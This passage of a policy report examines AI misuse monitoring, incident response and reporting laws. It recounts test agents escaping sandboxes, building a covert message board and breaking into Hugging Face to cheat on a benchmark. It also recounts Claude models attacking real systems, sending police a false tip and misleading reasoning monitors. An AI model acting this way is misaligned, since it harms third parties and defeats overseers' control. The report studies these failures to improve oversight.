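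Companies then use confirmed cases to improve the earlier steps. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts, and Anthropic used the results of its analysis to update the classifiers that look for the most dangerous users. Google also trains its models on realistic attacks so that they learn to ignore malicious instructions.

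### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. How far the company can trust a flag depends on how common the harm is:

| | Harm in 1 in 1,000 conversations | Harm in 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful conversations a day | 10,000 | 10 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 9,000 | 9 |
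| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,990 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 0.09% |

In general, the share of flags that are right is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of conversations that are harmful, d is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. When p is tiny, the false alarms swamp everything else.

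If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, the company would need about 104 people working eight-hour days to find nine cases of the rare harm a day. The average reviewer would see a real case about once every twelve working days, and might well have stopped expecting one by then. For half of a single classifier's flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 1,100.

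A second check uses far fewer resources than that. If a slower, more capable model reread the 10,009 flagged conversations, kept 90% of the harmful ones and threw out 99% of the false alarms, about 8 of the remaining 108 flags would be real cases, or 7.5%. A third check of the same quality would leave about 7 real cases and one false alarm, which one person could handle in a morning.

These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the checks make unrelated mistakes. All three models could wrongly flag a vaccine researcher's question about a virus for the same reason. Each check also misses some real cases, so the chain catches only 73% of them, and no later check can recover a conversation that the first classifier did not flag.

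Grouping flags by account can recover some of what the classifier missed. Suppose there are 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each a day. Across all of them, random false alarms would put three or more flags on an innocent account only about once every two days, while a user with ten harmful conversations would typically get nine flags. A company that investigated every account with three or more flags would therefore find that user almost every time, and could then find the harmful conversation the classifier missed. In practice, false alarms also cluster on certain accounts, since a professional security tester will set off a hacking classifier all week. Even so, by this arithmetic, long campaigns are much easier to detect than a single dangerous answer.

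OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a chain of this kind for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. The chain starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ends with a response by people. It covers a setting that monitoring had missed. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that its current monitor would have caught a July 2026 breach if it had been running.

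### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In the best example of transfer, a company's existing monitoring caught a state-backed hacking operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude's coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps.

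Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress at the December hearing that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. One of its existing detection systems, which include cyber classifiers and YARA rules, prompted an immediate human investigation, though Anthropic does not appear to have said which one. Its report attributes the detection to the attack being sustained, which fits the arithmetic on repeated flags. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also took steps to share technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies with which it had agreements.

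SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, considered two weeks fast for such a difficult detection but slow compared with the attack. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to log in to a victim's database, copy the contents and sort them by intelligence value. It could do that at least 56 times in a row in two weeks. A human operator then took five to 20 minutes to review the results. SANS wrote that the system made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic had first published the same rate, but later corrected it to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

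Critics disputed how much the episode showed. The public report names no victims and includes no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that outside defenders could use to check its claims. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

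Anthropic had conceded some of the technical points. According to its report, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including login details that didn't work. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The criticism casts little doubt on whether Anthropic detected the campaign. But if Claude was less autonomous than Anthropic estimated, the campaign was closer to ordinary hacking, and detecting it is weaker evidence of readiness for more serious threats.

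Even on Anthropic's account, the methods carried over only between similar cases. Its investigators had already dealt with a hacker who used Claude that summer, in an operation with much more human involvement than the later campaign. Their methods then worked on a better-resourced group with similar aims. This supports the idea that handling small cyberattacks gives practice for handling large ones. But the later campaign was espionage with a few confirmed intrusions, well short of a severe risk, and some of those intrusions succeeded before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

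### Similar cases in 2026

Several of the operations that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are comparable. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic disrupted the operation but doesn't appear to have published how long detection took, so outsiders can't tell whether it has become faster since 2025.

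Attackers are at least as fast as before. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, broke into one software company and began stealing data in bulk within hours. An attacker in the same set of cases used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks.

A biological case is better evidence that monitoring can help with severe risks. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus and concerned its ability to spread and escape the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines, so the flag could have been another false alarm. But Anthropic's staff saw that the applicants, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do the work at a military research institute, and investigated.

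They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

The process carried over from spam to virology fairly well, but the subject knowledge didn't. Somebody had to build a new classifier, and the reviewers had to understand which changes to a virus are dangerous. Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so it largely didn't interrupt two other researchers who redesigned venoms and toxins with Claude's help. They were professionals working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

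Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in this kind of biological work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. These programmes would replace some monitoring of what people ask with checks on who they are. Banks and chemical suppliers already have to make such checks.

Monitoring can also detect misuse too late to prevent it. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, though the test apparently failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that did not need Claude.

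### Privacy and evidence

Keeping more records of how people use an AI system makes monitoring more effective but reduces users' privacy. In the 2025 espionage case, part of the evidence for Chinese involvement was that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, stopped for lunch and observed Chinese national holidays. Nobody could have seen that pattern in a single conversation, or if the company had deleted its records every night.

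In 2026 Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible military uses. Anthropic could run the search only because it had records of this activity. Scientists doing civilian work might reasonably object to having their activity searched.

Some business customers buy access with "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store what they send or receive. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this. A classifier can in principle still check each message as it passes, so the provider keeps some ability to block dangerous requests, but it no longer has the material an investigator would need afterwards. The platform in the chikungunya case sent traffic through such a service, but Anthropic could see how the developers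 ran the platform through their other accounts, which were outside the service.

One compromise is to keep flagged conversations and delete the rest. Anthropic's privacy terms in 2025 let it keep conversations for up to two years if they broke its rules, far longer than ordinary chats that a user had deleted. In the earlier example, a company using the classifier to detect the rarer harm would keep about 0.1% of all conversations. This protects most users, though nearly all the people in the archive would be innocent. The approach also fails when investigators learn of a new kind of harm, because the classifier will not have flagged the earlier cases and the company will have deleted them.

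How long a company keeps its logs also matters. In 2025, two weeks passed between the first confirmed attack and its detection, so a company that deleted its logs after seven days could have lost the first half of the campaign. A month of records would have covered all of it. Privacy regulators and safety teams can therefore negotiate over a specific number of days, and staff who have handled real cases can better judge how many are needed.

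### Models that run on other people's computers

None of these steps works when a model runs outside the developer's systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer then receives no logs and has no account to ban. In the simple model introduced earlier, the developer's coverage is zero, so it has no chance of stopping a harmful event, however good its classifiers are.

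In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more worrying than the breakouts from company tests that summer. They want incident reporting to cover everyone involved in putting a model to use, including those who build agents on it and those who run them. Some of these organisations can see things the original developer cannot. But criminals running models on private servers will not report incidents, so in the worst cases victims will probably be the first to notice.

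Graham drew a different conclusion from the espionage case. Because the Chinese group had to use an American company's system, that company could detect it, disrupt it and tell the government, which he called "an enormous strategic advantage". He used this to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the factual point is sound. It also means that the value of what a developer has learned about monitoring depends on dangerous users continuing to need its models. One of the Chinese weapons researchers Anthropic banned in 2026 was already running another model on an internal network alongside Claude.

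### Reading a model's internal activity

The monitoring described so far was built mostly to watch users. To monitor the model itself, reviewers can read what it writes, including the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. This method is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

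An alternative to reading a model's text is to inspect its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Other tools translate activations into readable sentences. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a research digest, one such tool showed in pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested but did not write this in its output.

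Lindsey's update describes Anthropic's interpretability team, which spent years trying to explain fully how neural networks work. In December 2026 the team announced that it was concentrating on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on tools for turning internal activity into text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

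In monitoring, work on later risks has built capacity to address present-day harms, the reverse of what the claim predicts. Researchers developed many of these methods out of concern about advanced AI, and Anthropic now also uses probes to spot high-risk hackers among its customers. Everyday use may in turn improve the methods, because probes running on real traffic produce false alarms that engineers can study, while engineers have very few examples of models deceiving their developers.

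The tools are still immature. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. Probes, like any other classifier, can also produce more false alarms than correct detections when the behaviour they look for is rare. Lindsey's team does not yet consider its monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

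## Incident response inside AI companies

An alert from a monitor does no good unless it reaches someone who can halt the activity in time. Incident response is how a company tries to make that happen. The work falls into five stages:

1. Detect: a monitor, an employee or an outsider notices that something is wrong.
2. Escalate: whoever notices passes it to someone who can act.
3. Contain: that person stops the harm from growing, even if nobody understands the cause yet.
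4. Investigate: staff work out what happened and whom it affected.
5. Correct: the company changes the model, the safeguards or its own procedures, and decides when to resume.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an incident response framework for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. The framework starts with preparation. A company that has never decided who may withdraw a product will have to decide during the emergency.

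Their "deployment corrections" are the actions open to a developer once something has gone wrong. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the main ones:

| Correction | What the developer does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict users | Bans or limits particular accounts | Anthropic's bans in the 2025 espionage case |
| Limit frequency | Caps how many requests a user can make | A cap that slows an automated attack from hours to weeks |
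| Restrict features | Turns off an ability or a tool | Disabling web browsing while engineers fix a flaw in it |
| Restrict uses | Stops the model from doing a certain task for anyone | X's promise that Grok would stop undressing real people |
| Shut down | Withdraws the model | OpenAI's withdrawal in April 2025 of a GPT-4o update that flattered users |

A developer can combine these measures. The milder ones spare ordinary users, but they only work if the developer knows which users or features are causing the trouble. A shutdown doesn't require that knowledge, but it affects every customer, and O'Brien and colleagues discuss harm to the company as one reason a developer might hold back.

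Most items on the list also apply only when a model has customers. If a model misbehaves on its developer's own servers, the developer has no account to ban and can only cut off the model's tools or stop it altogether.

### Self-harm conversations on ChatGPT

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, but no person intervened and the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It had already acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

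If the complaint is right, OpenAI had a way to detect problems but no process for escalating them. About a month after the lawsuit, the company introduced parental controls. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set limits on its use, and if the software detects signs of acute distress, trained reviewers look at the case and can alert the parents. In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians and reported 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations.

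Those percentages describe the model's answers and don't measure what happened to the people who received them, and the alerts reach only parents who have linked accounts. Still, the company now had staff to review urgent flags and decide quickly whether to act, and it would need such staff to handle a much more dangerous alert.

### The breach of July 2026

The more dangerous alert came the following summer and did not involve customers. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of what followed. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

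The agents turned that service into a message board and then, by exploiting flaws in it that nobody had known about, into a route to the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives this sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training runs | One internal team saw both happen |
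| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during a test | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Had overloaded the package service and taken administrator control of it | After another alert, staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | Nothing |
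| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | After a third alert, staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

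The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

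The agents did all this to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents thought Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Most agents already had the correct answer, which was easy to find once they were online, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. Breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

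### Three missed signals

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem three times before the breach, and each time the response failed at a different stage.

In late May, the team that saw the messages and the forbidden internet access failed to make their significance clear to the people who would later lead the response. OpenAI has not explained why.

On 27 June the alert reached responders, who worked out that agents in the ExploitGym test were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. They then let the test run. They may have seen an innocent explanation for an alert that would be alarming anywhere else, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking.

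On 5 July staff contained the damage within a day. They took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence, revoked credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. This would have been a competent response to an outside attacker, but the attack came from OpenAI's own test, which OpenAI restarted two days later. By the next day the agents were back on the internet by another route. The leaders handling the incident had not realized the message board existed, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

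The response to the alert of 19 July was much better. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they were using for messages. Staff also found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had been using for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own breach, which led the companies to realise they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

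Even so, full containment took ten days. To stop a model quickly, a company has to know everywhere it is running. OpenAI had reportedly shut down every workload using the research model and related models by 23 July, but staff found another saved version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests. After the breach, OpenAI tried several safeguards on records or re-creations of what had happened:

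| Safeguard | Where OpenAI had been using it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | Customer products | Would have flagged the models' high-risk output in ExploitGym |
| Production instructions and the software around the model | Customer products | Cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run | Codex, OpenAI's coding product | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
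| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Many training runs and most internal coding | Would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |

OpenAI had deliberately switched off the classifiers because ExploitGym is meant to measure the most a model can do, and a classifier that blocks hacking would block the test. A monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff wouldn't affect the measurement, so OpenAI had much less reason to leave it off.

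The monitor also fits poorly with the claim that work on present-day harms builds capacity for later ones. OpenAI had been using it mainly to catch misbehaviour by its own models, not to protect customers from fraud or bad medical advice, so the safeguard that would have given the earliest warning came largely from work on the later risk. The case that customer protection builds capacity for later risks depends on the other three safeguards.

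All these results come from tests OpenAI ran itself after the incident. It called the findings on auto-review and production settings preliminary, and its technical report attributes the production settings to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex in another. For its review of past runs, OpenAI also used what it knew about the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on one incident should do well on that incident, but it may do worse on a later one that looks different.

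A 100-fold reduction may also be less protective than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents try to compromise infrastructure in 20% of runs, and that production settings cut this to 0.2%. A company that runs each of 898 tasks ten times should still expect about 18 attempts. In July, one success could have been enough, because the message board made one agent's discovery available to all the others.

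An alert a day earlier might not have prevented the breach either, because OpenAI had an alert two weeks earlier, on 27 June, and decided to carry on.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most useful change may be to how staff decide whether to pause an activity after an alert, the decision that went wrong on 27 June. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Previously, somebody had to make the case for stopping.

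The rule only helps if "it's part of a test" no longer counts as a reason to continue, because the responders in June would have had that reason well within half an hour. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between separate runs. If staff follow the list, they would escalate behaviour like what they saw in June.

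An agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the agents first got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal its internal settings, and 26 minutes later they had posted working credentials on the message board. They did not run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until about eleven hours later. If the first alert had come at 04:38, pausing the agents 30 minutes later would have been slightly too late to stop the theft of credentials but early enough to prevent nearly everything that followed. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the whole process could take an hour. The company is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

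The rule will also disrupt research if false alarms are common, as they are for any monitor that looks for rare behaviour. Researchers whose experiments keep stopping for nothing will put pressure on whoever is on call. That pressure is probably tolerable in the months after an embarrassing breach, but it is harder to know whether the company will still follow the rule after a year without one.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company has also tightened the isolation of its sandboxes, begun to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and moved staff to security and alignment. It paused some training and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

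Some of these corrections have no equivalent in O'Brien and colleagues' list, which covers models that customers can already use. In July, OpenAI had to quarantine a research model and halt the training of models derived from it.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure also alerted its competitors. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.

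These cases were simpler than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the machines online. Claude then attacked real targets with basic techniques. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed. As at OpenAI, the safeguards used on released models were off during the exercise.

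The first search missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, and widened the search to 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, finding no further cases as serious as the four. Companies use the same kind of two-step search to find rare misuse among customers, so this is a small but clear example of a product-monitoring method proving useful on a company's own models.

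Anthropic also ran its safeguards on past incidents, as OpenAI had, with more mixed results. The classifiers from one of its released models would have blocked all three original break-ins, and its newest live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and this misled the monitor too.

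That result makes OpenAI's claim about its own monitor less reassuring. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about attacking other companies, which is easy for a monitor to detect. A monitor has much less evidence when a model's reasoning concludes that the targets are fake, or when the model writes down less of its reasoning.

Anthropic was also misled at first. In July it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the model, largely because Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote. The early announcement was still worthwhile because victims needed to know, but a company's first account of an incident deserves some caution.

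### The police tip and the visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a less dramatic set of cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account of one of them. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden filling in forms. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip written as if from someone who might have seen a person "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

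The tip was marked as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. One dated from May and 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and officials had processed none of them when the problem came to light. In other cases, Claude models ran commands on a university's server and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

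| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three break-ins | False police tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First harmful act | 11 July | April | 18 July |
| Company understood what had happened | 20 July | 24 July | 28 September |
| Company told those affected | 20 July | 27 July | 7 or 8 October |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 9 October |

The least serious case took longest to report once the company knew about it. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. Under the 72-hour rule for personal data breaches, a company can send a first notice and add the details later. The rule probably didn't apply to an anonymous tip, but a team used to working that way would have called Philadelphia by 1 October. It is less clear whether any law required these companies to report. The EU's rules may not cover the internal model behind most of the July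 breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every disclosed case in tests, though those tests covered only known incidents.

### Switched off or overlooked

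These cases allow two readings. The more charitable one is that the companies had capacity that carried over to more dangerous models but failed to use it. The retrospective tests support this reading, with the reservations above, and so does the speed of the repairs. About five weeks after the July disclosure, OpenAI was requiring its reasoning monitor on the kind of test that had gone wrong, which it could not have done if it had needed to invent the monitor first.

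On a harsher reading, a company that builds its safeguards around products learns to look for danger among its customers and so overlooks what happens inside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the best evidence for this, a gap in safeguards on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had not treated those platforms as a possible source of risk. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, but it has raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

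Detection times show the same pattern. Anthropic noticed a state-backed group misusing Claude within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm, but took about three months to find the earliest of the three break-ins by its own models and more than two months to find the police tip. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a long hacking campaign leaves many more traces than a single web form.

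But overlooking internal use doesn't show that product safeguards drew attention away from it. There doesn't seem to be any reason to think that a company without those safeguards would have watched its own tests more closely. It would more likely have had fewer tools and no people on call. OpenAI was also already monitoring most of its internal coding, so it can't have been looking only at customers. The strongest hint of a trade-off is that, after the breach, OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment and gave its monitors much more computing power. These resources had been going to something else, though not necessarily to customer safeguards.

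The kinder reading is therefore more accurate about the tools, but it doesn't explain the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, when the alerts worked and reached people but did not prevent the breach. In June the responders knew that the activity came from the company's own test, and they let the test continue. In July staff closed the flaws they had found and restarted testing, although the leaders of the response had not understood what the agents' messages and internet access meant for containment. More practice with hackers and spammers would not obviously have corrected either decision, since that work rarely involves asking whether the company's own model is safe to keep running.

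Measured against the four steps the claim requires, the capacity fitted the severe case fairly well, but nobody applied it there in time. An incident was usually what prompted people to apply it, and the lesson did not spread far beyond the setting where the incident happened. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests in July because models it believed to be offline had reached real systems. But its other agents still had live internet access, and 19 of the 20 visa applications date from the following month.

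## Reporting incidents to governments

In 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves when to tell outsiders that their agents had broken into computer systems. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

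A legal duty to report means that the company no longer decides whether to report an incident. Officials who receive reports from several companies can also see a pattern that no single company could. Such duties are recent, and volunteers were keeping records of incidents before most of these laws existed.

### The voluntary databases

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, established the AI Incident Database, which takes reports from experts and the public. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the few independent databases rely mainly on news stories and other published accounts. These databases will usually miss events that no journalist hears about.

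MIT's AI Incident Tracker grades the same incidents by severity. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports on each incident and rates it for 13 types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT found that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The ratings apply to single incidents, so they miss harm that builds up across many events, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe.

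The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a monitor based on news articles. Software labels each event as either an incident, which has led to harm, or a hazard, which plausibly could. The software can mislabel events. One entry, the OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage*, classifies the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues as an incident and lists injury and death among the harms. But the patients in that study were written descriptions, so "hazard" would have been more accurate.

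None of the three seems to publish the share of its entries that concern frequent harms. Visitors to MIT's site can filter incidents by type and severity, but one incident can count under several types of harm, so the totals don't give the share. It is probably very high, since the databases depend on news of harm that has already happened, and few if any AI incidents have been on the scale of a severe risk.

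Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues criticised this focus in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). The AI Incident Database then held more than 2,000 reports, but it and similar projects covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. They did not track vulnerabilities or near misses and gave comparatively little attention to catastrophic risks. This is a serious gap because a near miss may be the only warning of a severe harm.

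Definitions of AI incidents have since improved more than the records of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, though it reports that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The OECD's hazard label can also cover near misses. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their break-ins, a database built on news could include them, even though the models were being tested. But on the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to a test and let the test continue. Only OpenAI knew about that alert, so no news-based database could have recorded it while the warning was still useful.

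### What the laws require

A reporting law can reach such events because it applies to the company that holds the logs. The table compares two duties under the EU's AI Act with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Internal testing | In effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | Generally not, apart from tests in real-world conditions | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
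| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident", with much the same meaning | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Disputed | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, the police or another suitable authority | Yes, above the threshold | 1 January 2026 |
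| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, above the threshold | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems is the closest to the present-day harms discussed earlier. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a provider might have to report a triage tool that unlawfully discriminated against some patients. But the EU postponed its high-risk requirements in 2026, so the duty should begin to apply to listed uses such as triage in December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices in August 2028.

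SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. An encyclopedia entry on New York's law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

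- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk that becomes real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside an evaluation, in a way that increases catastrophic risk

An analysis prepared for the California Legislature puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The text published by the New York State Senate includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its definition of catastrophic risk, but an escape qualifies only if it threatens harm on that scale.

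An incident report in California can be very brief. According to the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, it gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office may choose not to review their reports. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

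These documents are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption may make companies more candid, but other developers will learn little from the documents. The office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### The July 2026 breach under each law

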